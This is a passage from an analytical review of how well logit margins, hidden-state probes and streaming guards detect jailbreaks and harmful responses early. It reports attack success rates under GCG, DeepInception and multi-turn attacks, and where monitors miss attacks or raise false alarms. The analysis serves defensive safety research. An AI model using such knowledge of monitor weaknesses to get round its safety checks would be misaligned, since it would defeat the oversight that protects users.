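| No reversal | 261 | 263 | 50% |
| All runs | 435 | 285 | 60% |

A reversal is good evidence that the attack failed. The lack of one is weak evidence either way, because most failed attacks had no reversal, and the 524 runs without one split almost evenly between failure and success.

### What the positive start adds

The published counts also allow separate tests of the two halves of the definition. The generation-time mean was positive in 216 failures and 263 successes, and negative in 219 failures and 22 successes. Also requiring a positive $S_0$ removes 45 of those 219 failures and none of the 22 successes.

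| Rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Flagged runs that failed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mean | 219 | 22 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Negative mean and positive $S_0$ | 174 | 22 | 89% | 0.66 |

The AUCs here treat each rule as a yes-or-no score. The mean has an AUC of 0.758 when used as a number. Reducing it to its sign loses some information, and adding the condition on $S_0$ loses more, so sign reversal predicts failure less well than the sign of the mean alone.

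A positive $S_0$ is a weak condition because nearly every run meets it. The average on harmful prompts is positive in all 12 combinations of model and attack. A positive $S_0$ also doesn't mean that the model is about to comply. Under MCM, only 5% of attacks on Llama and Mistral succeeded, yet the average $S_0$ was +1.45 for Llama and +4.51 for Mistral. The 45 failures with a negative $S_0$ probably come mostly from Llama under GCG and MCM, the only two combinations where the average is below 3.

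A refusal can also start with a positive margin. In the earlier worked example, the margin was +2.0 although the most likely token was "I". A response that refuses from its first word can therefore count as a reversal even though the model's behaviour did not change.

### Harmless answers show the same fall

A falling margin does not show that refusal is taking over, because the margin also falls, and usually by more, when the request is harmless. In Park and colleagues' averages, the generation-time mean is lower than $S_0$ in all 12 conditions, both for harmful prompts and for benign prompts in the same format. The fall is larger for the benign prompts in nine of the 12. For Llama under MCM, the average drops by 2.9 on harmful prompts and by 5.1 on benign ones.

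Under GCG, the average benign run even meets the definition of a reversal on three of the four models:

| Model, GCG format | Harmful: $S_0$ | Harmful: mean | Benign: $S_0$ | Benign: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.62 | −0.99 | 4.29 | −0.53 |
| Mistral | 3.14 | +0.16 | 4.76 | −0.52 |
| Qwen | 7.13 | +0.71 | 12.80 | −0.60 |
| Gemma | 4.46 | +0.68 | 8.63 | +1.07 |

On Mistral and Qwen, the harmless requests produce the pattern and the harmful ones don't.

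The choice of words in the lists probably explains why the margin falls after the first position. Many compliance entries, such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here's", are ways to open an answer, so their logits should be high at the first position and drop once the answer is under way, whatever its topic. Park and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the compliance words merely mark the start of any response, and reply that the full margin usually predicts success better than the refusal words alone. This supports using the margin to rank runs, but it doesn't make the fall a sign of refusal.

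Park and colleagues compute reversal only on harmful prompts because the sign on benign prompts depends mostly on the format. They attribute the negative means on benign prompts under GCG to its single-turn format, which differs from MCM's four turns. The number of turns can't be the full explanation, since DeepInception is also normally a single prompt and its means on benign prompts are positive on all four models.

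The restriction is reasonable in a study where every prompt has a label. But someone monitoring real traffic would have to know that a request is harmful before they could learn anything from a reversal, and even then the format could have caused the reversal.

### Where zero falls depends on the word lists

Both halves of the definition compare a score with zero, so it matters whether zero is a meaningful boundary. Park and colleagues' test of five word lists, on 60 harmful prompts given to Llama under MCM, provides the evidence. The AUC hardly moved between lists, as described earlier, but the averages moved a great deal:

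| Word lists | Average $S_0$ | Average mean | Average run reverses? | AUC of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.55 | −1.44 | Yes | 0.971 |
| Without "Sorry" | +2.21 | −1.39 | Yes | 0.971 |
| More refusal words | −0.43 | −1.85 | No | 0.989 |
| More compliance words | +4.00 | +0.52 | No | 0.964 |
| Five entries only | −2.61 | −1.57 | No | 0.978 |

For the same model and prompts, the average run starts on the compliance side and ends on the refusal side with the original lists. It stays on the compliance side with more compliance words, and on the refusal side with five entries.

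The standard deviations can be used to estimate how many runs change category. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 98% of runs have a negative mean with the original lists, but only about 17% do when more compliance words are added. With the five-entry lists, only about 7% of runs have a positive $S_0$, so at most about 7% could be reversals.

Even the direction of the change depends on the lists. The average margin falls by about 3.0 from the first position to the rest of the response with the original lists, but rises by about 1.0 with the five-entry lists.

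AUC survives all this because it depends only on how the runs rank. If a new list adds the same constant $c$ to every run's score, then

$$S_i + c > S_j + c \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S_i > S_j,$$

so the ranking is unchanged, while any score between $-c$ and zero changes sign. Real changes to the lists aren't exactly constant shifts, but the stable AUCs suggest that they act much like one. (The small number of successes makes the AUCs imprecise, but not the averages.)

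Some evidence supports zero as the dividing line. Park and colleagues checked where the refusal tokens rank in the full vocabulary. When the margin was negative, the highest-ranked refusal token was typically near the top, and when it was positive, refusal tokens ranked lower by orders of magnitude. So with the original lists, the sign carries information about which words are likely to come next. Grammar may explain part of this, because the expanded refusal list contains common tokens such as "I" and " can", which also rank highly in ordinary sentences.

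The number of sign changes is also reproducible across responses to the same prompt. Park and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Llama at several temperatures and counted how often the margin changed sign in each. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that lies between prompts rather than between samples of the same prompt, was 0.90 to 0.93. Random noise would not make the counts this consistent, but the format of the prompt could.

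The four models also differ in where their means lie relative to zero. On Gemma, the mean, averaged over harmful prompts, is positive under every attack. Under MCM, 82% of the attacks on Gemma failed, and the average over those failures works out to about +0.4. Many of Gemma's failed attacks therefore never count as reversals, which helps explain why most failures in the pooled data show no reversal.

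The boundary at zero works much better on Llama. Averaged over harmful prompts, the mean is negative under all three attacks, but it is positive for 38 of the 41 successful attacks. Using reference runs to choose a separate threshold for each model and prompt format would probably make the sign more useful elsewhere.

### Does the margin follow refusal inside the model?

A sign that depends on the word lists could still track something real in the model's activations. To check, Park and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model:

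1. Run harmful and benign reference prompts through the model and record the hidden state at the last prompt token, in a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Subtract the average benign state from the average harmful state, and scale the result to length one.
3. At each step of a response, measure how far the hidden state lies along this direction.

A high value means the state resembles those for harmful prompts, which these models usually refuse. If the logit margin tracks the same thing, the two should be negatively correlated. The table gives their correlation over steps 0 to 4, how often they agree in sign, and how well three scores predict whether an attack succeeds.

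| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, MCM | −0.70 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Correlation, GCG | −0.78 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| Correlation, DeepInception | −0.79 | +0.17 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| Sign agreement | 66–76% | 46–53% | 53–58% | 55–62% |
| AUC, generation-time mean | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 |
| AUC, number of sign changes | 0.894 | 0.572 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
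| AUC, refusal-direction probe | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that ten of the 12 correlations have the expected sign. This is a weak test, because even Mistral's correlation of −0.14 under DeepInception meets it, though it accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The rates of sign agreement are more direct evidence about reversal, and outside Llama they are not far from chance.

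The choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results. Ten of the correlations had the expected sign with directions from a quarter of the way through the network, and 11 did with directions from three quarters of the way through. Llama's results remained the strongest in both cases. The word lists may partly explain the weak results. When Park and colleagues ranked each model's vocabulary along its refusal direction, "Sorry" was at the 89th percentile for Llama but only at the 50th for Gemma, which means that it points towards neither refusal nor compliance in Gemma.

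The refusal-direction probe's higher average AUC comes entirely from Qwen and Mistral. On Gemma the probe ties with the generation-time mean, and on Llama the logits do better. A developer with a Llama-like model would gain little from reading its hidden states for this purpose.

Neither measurement isolates a decision to refuse. The direction comes from prompts labelled harmful or benign, so it can also encode harmfulness, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The projection also depends on wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer, tracked a similar projection during the response. Starting the answers to the same harmful prompts with a harmless opening moved the projection even further than the attack's opening did. The paper concludes that the projection reflects the token at that position and doesn't cleanly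 measure refusal.

On Llama, the logit margin most often moves one step before the hidden-state projection. Park and colleagues suggest this is because the logits influence which token the model writes, and that token then changes the next hidden state, so the one-step lead may not be an early warning.

### Signs of harm that don't lead to refusal

Other studies have looked for safety signals in hidden states before the response begins. Their results make it harder to interpret a change of sign as the moment when a model detects a harmful request.

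In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a cake recipe. They copied hidden states from the harmful run into the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request. On Llama-3.2-3B, copying states from the token just after the harmful word caused a refusal in up to about 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for states from the last prompt token, where $S_0$ comes from.

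They call this pattern a refusal trajectory, but it runs across the prompt's tokens and the model's layers, not across the steps of a response. Their detector, SALO, searches this grid of hidden states for local patterns. Which token positions it reads matters under GCG, which adds its suffix after the harmful request. In these models each token's state depends only on that token and those before it, so the suffix can change the state at the last prompt position but not the states for the request itself.

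| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harmful prompts caught | GCG prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last prompt token | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained linear probe | 93.4% | 64.2% |
| SALO | 98.3% | 85.4% |

All three thresholds allow false alarms on 10% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal direction misses most direct requests even with no attack, so the linear probe is a fairer baseline for judging SALO's advantage. The direction's low score under GCG doesn't mean the model complied, since 88% of these GCG attacks on Llama failed even without a defence. Hu and colleagues say SALO can fail when the model can't decode a request, for example one in Base64, because there may be no refusal pattern to find.

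A gap between detecting harm and refusing it also appears across layers. Liu, He and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden state at the last prompt token in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Wrapping harmful requests in role-play and similar framings cut the refusal rate by 41% but the middle-layer classifiers' performance by only 6%. They call this a gap between recognition and enforcement, meaning that the activations contain information about the harm, but it doesn't reliably affect the answer.

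The classifiers may recognise something narrower than harm in general. The harmful training examples were 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images, and the benign ones were descriptions of scenes at home. The classifiers did well from the first layer onwards, which suggests that vocabulary explains part of the result. Liu, He and colleagues also state that the model does not necessarily use a feature that a classifier can read.

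*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that skip some layers to save computation. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the internal score at layer 20 was on the dangerous side, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

In all three studies, the signal exists before the first response token. If the margin turns negative ten tokens later, the model's activations may therefore have already distinguished the request from a harmless one. The change of sign could mark when that information begins to affect the wording, or only a change in the wording itself. Likewise, a successful attack without a change of sign isn't evidence that the activations failed to make this distinction.

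### A sign change with the opposite meaning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, do follow hidden states through the response, and they also define a margin that can change sign. They first fit two regions to the hidden states of 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each step, they measure the distance $d_B$ from the current state to the benign centre and $d_M$ to the malicious centre, allowing for how spread out each group is. The safety margin is

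$$\gamma - (d_B - d_M),$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold set for each model. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2. A state with $d_B = 1.0$ and $d_M = 1.6$ has a margin of +0.8. If the response drifts to $d_B = 2.0$ and $d_M = 1.2$, the margin drops to −0.6.

Here, a change from positive to negative means that the model's defence has failed and it is writing something harmful. In Park and colleagues' study, the same change means that the model is moving towards refusal. The findings are compatible because one margin measures the kind of content and the other compares two sets of words, so the meaning of a negative margin depends on how each study defines it.

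The models also differ in when the margin changes sign. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' average over jailbreaks, Llama 2's margin stayed positive for more than 37 steps, while Vicuna's fell almost immediately.

Even with a threshold for each model, the system doesn't rely on the sign alone. When the smoothed risk score stays above the threshold for three steps in a row, the system pauses the response and asks a language model to read the prompt and the text so far. This check reduced the false alarm rate on harmless requests to Vicuna from 18.4% to about 1%. The hidden states are useful for choosing when to check, and the language model then judges from the text whether the response is harmful.

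### Reversals that the text shows

If a model starts to help and then refuses, the change is visible in the finished answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports 31 such cases among the responses its method had missed. The method recognises refusals by how they open, so it can miss one that begins helpfully. Two language models read the missed responses and noted how each began and where it first declined. In the 31 cases, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens in, and within 64 tokens in all but one, so a record as long as Park and colleagues' would have captured nearly all of them.

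The logit definition could miss some of these. Suppose a response has a margin of +1.5 for 21 steps, then begins to refuse, and has a margin of −0.5 for the remaining 43. The mean is

$$\frac{21 \times 1.5 - 43 \times 0.5}{64} \approx +0.16,$$

so the response doesn't count as a reversal, even though a reader would see one.

Park and colleagues' definition of a sign reversal also excludes runs that start on the refusal side and move to compliance, a change that matters more for safety. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a model on harmful data and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 68 of them, the initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, and 52 of those responses went on to include harmful content. Fine-tuning of this kind damages a model's safety training, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary models. But a classifier that reads the whole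 answer can catch the harmful part of a response that changes in this way.

Logits are necessary only when their balance shifts without changing the words. The best candidates in Park and colleagues' data are the 22 successful attacks with a negative mean margin, in which the model wrote a harmful answer although the refusal words had the higher average logits. A developer might want to know about such near-refusals. But 12 of the 22 come from Qwen under MCM, where the margin's correlation with the refusal direction has the wrong sign. Another seven come from GCG attacks, four on Qwen and three on Mistral, where the correlation is weak to moderate. Only three come from Llama, the one model on which the margin follows the refusal direction closely. The published archive omits the responses, so outsiders can't check whether those three contain a warning or a half-refusal that a reader would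 have noticed.

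## How early can a harmful answer be detected?

A monitor that stops a response after ten tokens may be forecasting whether the finished response will be harmful, or detecting harm in the text so far. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "Sure! Here is how to get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi: Step 1." Nobody could break into a network with those words, so there is no harm to detect yet. But harm is very likely to follow, and a good forecast would already rate the risk as high.

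An answer can also begin safely and become harmful later. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that first warns that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then says "However" and offers a step-by-step guide. A forecast of harm from the first sentence would probably be low, and a detector would find nothing until after the "However".

Forecasting harm requires labels for how the response ends, while detecting it requires labels for where the harm starts. An alarm a few words before the first harmful word is therefore correct as a forecast but a mistake as a detection.

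### How to draw a detection curve

A detection curve plots how well a score works against how much of the response it uses:

1. Collect finished responses and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Cut every response after its first $k$ tokens.
3. Score the prefixes and compute the AUC against the labels of the full responses.
4. Repeat for other values of $k$.

Because the labels describe the finished responses, a curve like this measures forecasting at small $k$. As $k$ grows and harmful text begins to appear in the prefixes, it measures a mixture of forecasting and detection.

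Some researchers plot detection against the percentage of the response generated instead of the number of tokens. That works in a study, but a live monitor can't determine when a response is 30% complete because the final length isn't known yet.

Each point on a curve also assumes one check per response, so the curve can't be used directly as a stopping rule. A monitor that checks 20 times, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would stop $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, of harmless responses if the errors were independent. Errors on overlapping prefixes are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but each extra check still adds a chance of a false alarm.

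Park and colleagues report enough points to sketch a curve for the logit margin. The right-hand column averages the AUCs of the 12 combinations of model and attack:

| Part of the trajectory | AUC, all 720 runs pooled | AUC, averaged within conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation ($S_0$) | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| First three steps | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| First five steps | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |

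The pooled curve rises quickly and is higher at five steps than over the whole response. Within a condition, though, the first five steps add only about 0.01 to the AUC of $S_0$. Most of the pooled rise therefore seems to come from telling models and attacks apart, which also made crossing time look better than it was. This would help an operator only if live traffic had a similar mix of attacks.

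Over the same five steps, the hidden-state regression's AUC, averaged across the four models, rises from 0.765 after the first step to 0.803 after the fifth, while the margin's AUC stays just below 0.70. The word lists therefore miss most of the information that the hidden states gain during those steps.

### Stopping a response that shows no sign of refusal

Park and colleagues use crossing time to decide whether to halt a response. If the margin has not fallen below zero by step five, the system stops the model and replaces the rest of the response with a standard refusal. The rule checks only for signs of refusal, so it treats any response without one in the first five tokens as harmful.

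Overall, the rule cuts the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. Converted to counts, with 240 runs per attack, the effect looks like this:

| Attack | Successful attacks without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 139 | 8 |
| GCG | 105 | 45 |
| MCM (multi-turn) | 41 | 41 |
| All | 285 | 94 |

DeepInception almost stops working, and MCM is unaffected. GCG successes fall from 46 to 5 on Qwen, but only from 34 to 32 on Mistral.

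The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions. It flags a response unless the margin drops below zero within five steps, so the margin must have dropped below zero in every one of those answers. The model had no reason to refuse these questions, so the negative margins can't indicate refusal. The likelier cause is the drop described earlier, when opening words such as "Sure" lose their high logits.

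If so, the rule catches answers whose margin drops late, and the timing of that drop depends heavily on the prompt's format. The rule halted 67% of the successful attacks (191 of 285), not much more than the 46.0% of answers it halted when Park and colleagues put harmless requests in the same wrappers. MCM, which uses an ordinary-looking four-turn conversation, seems to produce answers whose margins drop as early as those of plain questions.

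To reduce the false halts, Park and colleagues add a gate. The system now halts a response only if

$$t_{\text{cross}} > 5 \quad\text{and}\quad S_0 < 6.3.$$

The gate exempts responses with a high pre-generation score $S_0$, on the premise that harmful requests tend to score lower than harmless ones in the same format. It reduces false halts on wrapped harmless requests from 46.0% to 12.6%. However, the attack success rate falls by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5, so over a third of the benefit is lost.

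| Model | Average $S_0$, harmless requests in attack format | False halts without gate | With gate | Cut in attack success without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.5 to 12.9 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 40.6 points | 16.1 points |
| Gemma | 6.7 to 9.7 | 37.8% | 0.0% | 20.0 points | 10.6 points |
| Llama | 4.3 to 6.5 | 52.8% | 6.1% | 17.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Mistral | 3.1 to 5.3 | 45.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 points | 27.8 points |

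The gate applies the same raw threshold, 6.3, to four models whose scores are on different scales. On Qwen, the harmless requests score far above 6.3, so the gate exempts all of them. But the average harmful request also scores above 6.3 under all three attacks, and the rule loses more than half its effect. On Mistral, nearly everything scores below 6.3, so the gate exempts almost nothing, and about 80 of the remaining 91 false halts come from that model. A separate threshold for each model would be an obvious improvement.

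Park and colleagues rightly present the rule as a probe of the signal and not as a complete defence. The practical importance of its false halts would depend on how often ordinary users write prompts that resemble attack templates, such as the nested role-play that some people write for fun.

### Reading the text as it arrives

A text classifier can also classify a response from its first few words, and Mishra and colleagues measured how well this works. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models, and a language model labeled 3.66% of the 41,944 responses harmful. They then fine-tuned five classifiers on full responses and tested them on prefixes, from 0% to 100% of the response in steps of 10%.

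Because harmful responses are rare in this collection, the reported metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses the classifier flags. The AUPRC averages precision over the range of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful responses, about 0.036 here, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

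After 30% of the response, the classifiers had reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of the five, most of the gain was already there at 10%. These ratios look less impressive next to what the same classifiers could do with no response at all:

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full response | Share of full AUPRC before any response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
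| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

Four of the classifiers reach more than half of their final score from the prompt alone. Llama Guard gets almost no information from the prompt, so it is a better test of how early the response itself reveals harm. With 30% of the response, its AUPRC reached about 0.78, or 88% of its final value.

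Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that actually stops responses, so their curves don't show how many harmless answers it would cut off. Moving a classifier from full responses to prefixes can go badly wrong on exactly this point. Li and colleagues trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B on full responses, then had it judge the text again after every new token. They compared it with their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a model of the same size that they trained to judge incomplete text:

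| Classifier | What it reads | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full responses | The full response | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on full responses | Every prefix | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| SCM | Every prefix | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The standard classifier flagged more than a third of harmless responses when it judged every prefix. For ModernBERT, a much smaller model, the false alarm rate rose only from 3.1% to 9.3%.

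SCM learns from about 29,000 responses with a label on every word. A language model first marks the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. SCM also learns to predict whether the whole response is harmful, and training penalizes conflicts between its word-level and response-level predictions. In use, it stops the response once it has flagged $k$ tokens. Raising $k$ towards 10 increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowers recall from about 0.99 to 0.91, so an operator can set $k$ to balance false alarms against missed harm.

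SCM caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. This may not be forecasting, since a detector could simply react to harmful words that have already appeared. The harmful responses in the data average about 416 words, and roughly a third of those words are labelled harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. The first 10% of a typical harmful response is therefore about 42 words long and already contains about 14 words labelled harmful.

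Developers have since built the same idea into products. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming guard that adds a small classifier on top of a language model and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. According to Qwen's announcement, the guard checks the prompt first and, if the conversation goes ahead, classifies each token of the answer as the monitored model generates it. Because the guard reads text, it can monitor a model even if the operator can't see its logits.

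*PGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba group, has the highest figure for early alarms. It attaches a small classifier to the hidden states of the model that is writing the response. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. PGuard also uses information from the prompt when it judges the response, so some of its earliest alarms may be reactions to a harmful request rather than to the answer. The same could be true of any guard that reads the prompt.

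### Do the alarms come before the harm?

Judging whether an alarm comes too early requires knowing where the harm begins. For *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 unsafe responses, and the first marked token in each response counted as the start of the harm. Fang and colleagues then recorded where three streaming guards raised their first alarm, as a fraction of the response's length.

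Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM raised far more of their alarms near the beginning than the human marks would justify. Fang and colleagues call these interceptions premature and suggest that the two guards react to individual keywords. Their own guard, NExT-Guard, raised alarms at positions that closely followed the human ones. It takes an existing text guard and finds 32 features in its hidden states that differ most between safe and unsafe examples. It then stops the response when a weighted sum of those features is too high. (These are hidden states of the guard, not of the model that writes the answer, so this method also works from text.)

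Whether the early alarms are errors depends on the guard's job. If the job is to forecast harm, an alarm before the first unsafe token is correct, since all 300 responses did become unsafe, and it spares the user the harmful text. The test can't show that the guards over-trigger, because it includes no responses that stay harmless.

The comparison also uses the overall distribution of alarms, not the gap between alarm and harm in each response. Suppose harm starts 20% of the way through one response and 60% of the way through another, and a guard flags the first at 60% and the second at 20%. The distributions of harm and alarms match perfectly, even though the first alarm is late and the second is early.

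*PGuard* also reports a test on harmless answers, and its results are evidence against the idea that Qwen3Guard-Stream mostly reacts to isolated keywords. On answers to the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark full of such keywords, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised false alarms in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 6.3% for SCM and 58.4% for NExT-Guard. The NExT-Guard figure is less trustworthy because Fang and colleagues built their version on a model trained as a safety guard, while the re-test used an ordinary Qwen3-8B and a threshold that had to be calibrated for it.

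Text prefixes therefore support both tasks, and early-detection curves don't require logits. It is still unclear whether logits improve the forecast for the same number of tokens.

### ProbGuard: training a guard to forecast

The most direct evidence on early detection comes from ProbGuard, the monitor that Huang and colleagues train on output probabilities. Unlike the other guards, it is explicitly designed to estimate, after the first $k$ tokens, the probability that the full response will be unsafe.

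Nobody can read that probability off a single response, so the first step is to estimate it:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it write $k$ tokens, with $k$ between 5 and 15 for training.
2. From that point, sample 16 separate continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1.
3. Have a text judge label each full response safe or unsafe.
4. Use the share of unsafe responses as the target.

If 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.25. A label from one finished response would have been 0 or 1, depending on which continuation was sampled. Targets from 16 samples are still somewhat noisy. Compared with estimates from 128 continuations, they had a typical error of 0.07, and 3.6% fell on the other side of the line between safe and unsafe.

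The judge's mistakes add further error to the targets. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses in human-labelled data, so even a prefix that always leads to a safe answer could have a target of about 0.06. Huang and colleagues also use this judge to compute the targets in their calibration tests, so a guard that had learned the judge's mistakes would get credit for them.

The second step is to turn the probabilities into an input that works for any model. Models have different vocabularies, so a list of token numbers from Llama would mean nothing to a guard based on Qwen. ProbGuard takes the 50 likeliest tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and converts each token to text and then into the guard's own tokens. It looks up the embedding of each one, which is the vector that the guard uses to represent that piece of text, and averages them by probability:

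$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}.$$

Here $\bar p_{i,j}$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $e_{i,j}$ is its embedding. In the earlier example of two models that write the same answer, a guard that reads the text receives the embedding of "Here" for both. ProbGuard receives a vector close to "Here" for model A and one about halfway between "Here" and "I" for model B, which nearly refused.

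The guard is a language model (Qwen3-8B in the main version). It reads the prompt followed by the vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, and training pushes its output towards the target. The training set contains 3,000 harmful prompts.

### What ProbGuard achieves in ten tokens

Huang and colleagues score the forecasts in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target, so predicting 0.6 when the target is 0.5 gives 0.01. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and compares the average prediction with the average target in each bin. Lower is better for both. The two measures can rank guards differently, because a guard that predicted the overall average risk for every prompt would have an ECE near zero but couldn't tell prompts apart.

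When Qwen3-8B answers prompts from the PKU safety dataset, ProbGuard's Brier score after ten tokens is 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 other methods. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.34. Noise in the targets alone would account for about 0.005 of either Brier score, so ProbGuard has little room left to improve.

ProbGuard's predictions of the outcome improve little after the fifth token. Its Brier score falls only from 0.0174 after five tokens to 0.0157 after 20. This agrees with Park and colleagues' view that the start of a response is informative, though ProbGuard's score is much better than theirs.

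The second test is closer to deployment. Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with six jailbreak methods, using 100 harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, and let each guard stop the response after ten tokens. GPT-5 judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six methods:

| Guard | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.7% | 2.2% |
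| SCM | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard | 0.8% | 0.7% |

No attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against ProbGuard on either benchmark. The two streaming guards did worse, perhaps because they mainly detect harm in text that has already been generated, and ten tokens rarely contain much harm.

This test doesn't measure false alarms, because every prompt in it is harmful. A guard that stopped every response would score 0%. Each guard used the threshold that maximised its F1 on held-out PKU data, which discourages stopping everything, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many harmless answers ProbGuard would cut off at that threshold. Park and colleagues' halt rule looked much better before they tested it on harmless requests in attack format, and ProbGuard needs the same test.

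### How much do the probabilities add?

ProbGuard differs from the other guards in its input, training target and training data, so its lead over them could come from any of the three. Huang and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates the effect of the input. They kept the training target fixed and gave the guard the response's tokens instead of the probability-weighted vectors. They compared the two versions on the PKU prompts at ten tokens. Both versions were trained on outputs from Qwen3-8B, so neither had been trained on outputs from Llama or Gemma.

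| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, best other method | 0.1151 | 0.0881 | 0.0101 |
| Brier, same training with tokens | 0.0159 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Brier, ProbGuard with probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |
| ECE, same training with tokens | 0.0179 | 0.0409 | 0.0058 |
| ECE, ProbGuard with probabilities | 0.0249 | 0.0275 | 0.0070 |

Reading the probabilities improves the Brier score on all three models, by 11%, 21% and 22%, but the version that reads only tokens has the better calibration error on Qwen and Gemma. Neither difference is large compared with the gap between either version and the other methods. The token-only version keeps 98% of ProbGuard's lead in Brier score on Qwen, 91% on Llama and 79% on Gemma.

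Most of the lead therefore seems to come from how Huang and colleagues trained the guard, because the other methods never learned to output the share of continuations that turn out unsafe. If the true risk after ten tokens is 60% and a guard returns 0.95, its warning is reasonable, but the gap adds 0.12 to the Brier score. A text classifier trained on the 16-continuation target could get most of the benefit. Building that target requires the ability to continue the model's own responses, but the finished classifier would need only text.

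The probabilities should add little, because a model's next logits depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, not on the alternatives it did not pick. Past probabilities can improve a forecast only indirectly, by revealing something about the model, such as how close it tends to be to refusing. A guard trained on one model's responses has already learned much of this, so it should gain more from the probabilities when it monitors an unfamiliar model. The improvement in Brier score is indeed about twice as large on Llama and Gemma as on Qwen.

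Three models and one dataset are too few to establish that pattern, and the published comparison has no confidence intervals. It also tests tokens and probabilities only separately, never together. ProbGuard's input doesn't mark which token the model picked, so when "Here" and "I" were almost equally likely, the guard has to infer the choice from the next step's probabilities. At the last step of the prefix, there is no next step to infer it from. A guard with both inputs might do better than either version. Huang and colleagues also didn't repeat the jailbreak test with the token version, so we don't know whether the probabilities stop any attacks that the same training on text would miss.

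## When does the finished text give the better judgement?

In an appendix to Park and colleagues' study, counting words in the finished response predicts attack success better than any of their logit scores. Over 2,040 responses from the four models, the count has an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.701 for the best logit summary.

### Counting words in the answer

The method picks its words from the data:

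1. Put the successful attacks in one group, and the failed attacks and the answers to harmless requests in another.
2. For every word $w$ that appears at least five times, compute $\log P(w \mid \text{success}) - \log P(w \mid \text{other})$, after adding one to each count to avoid zeros.
3. Keep the 25 words with the largest values, ignoring the sign. Words typical of successful attacks form the compliance list, and the rest form the refusal list.
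4. Count the listed words in each response. The score is refusal words minus compliance words, divided by their total.

Park and colleagues also ran step 4 with the hand-written lists behind the logit margin:

| Score | AUC, all models (2,040 responses) | AUC, Llama only (840) |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 0.630 | 0.702 |
| Margin, first five steps | 0.701 | 0.735 |
| Margin, whole response | 0.691 | 0.787 |
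| Word count, hand-written lists | 0.674 | 0.774 |
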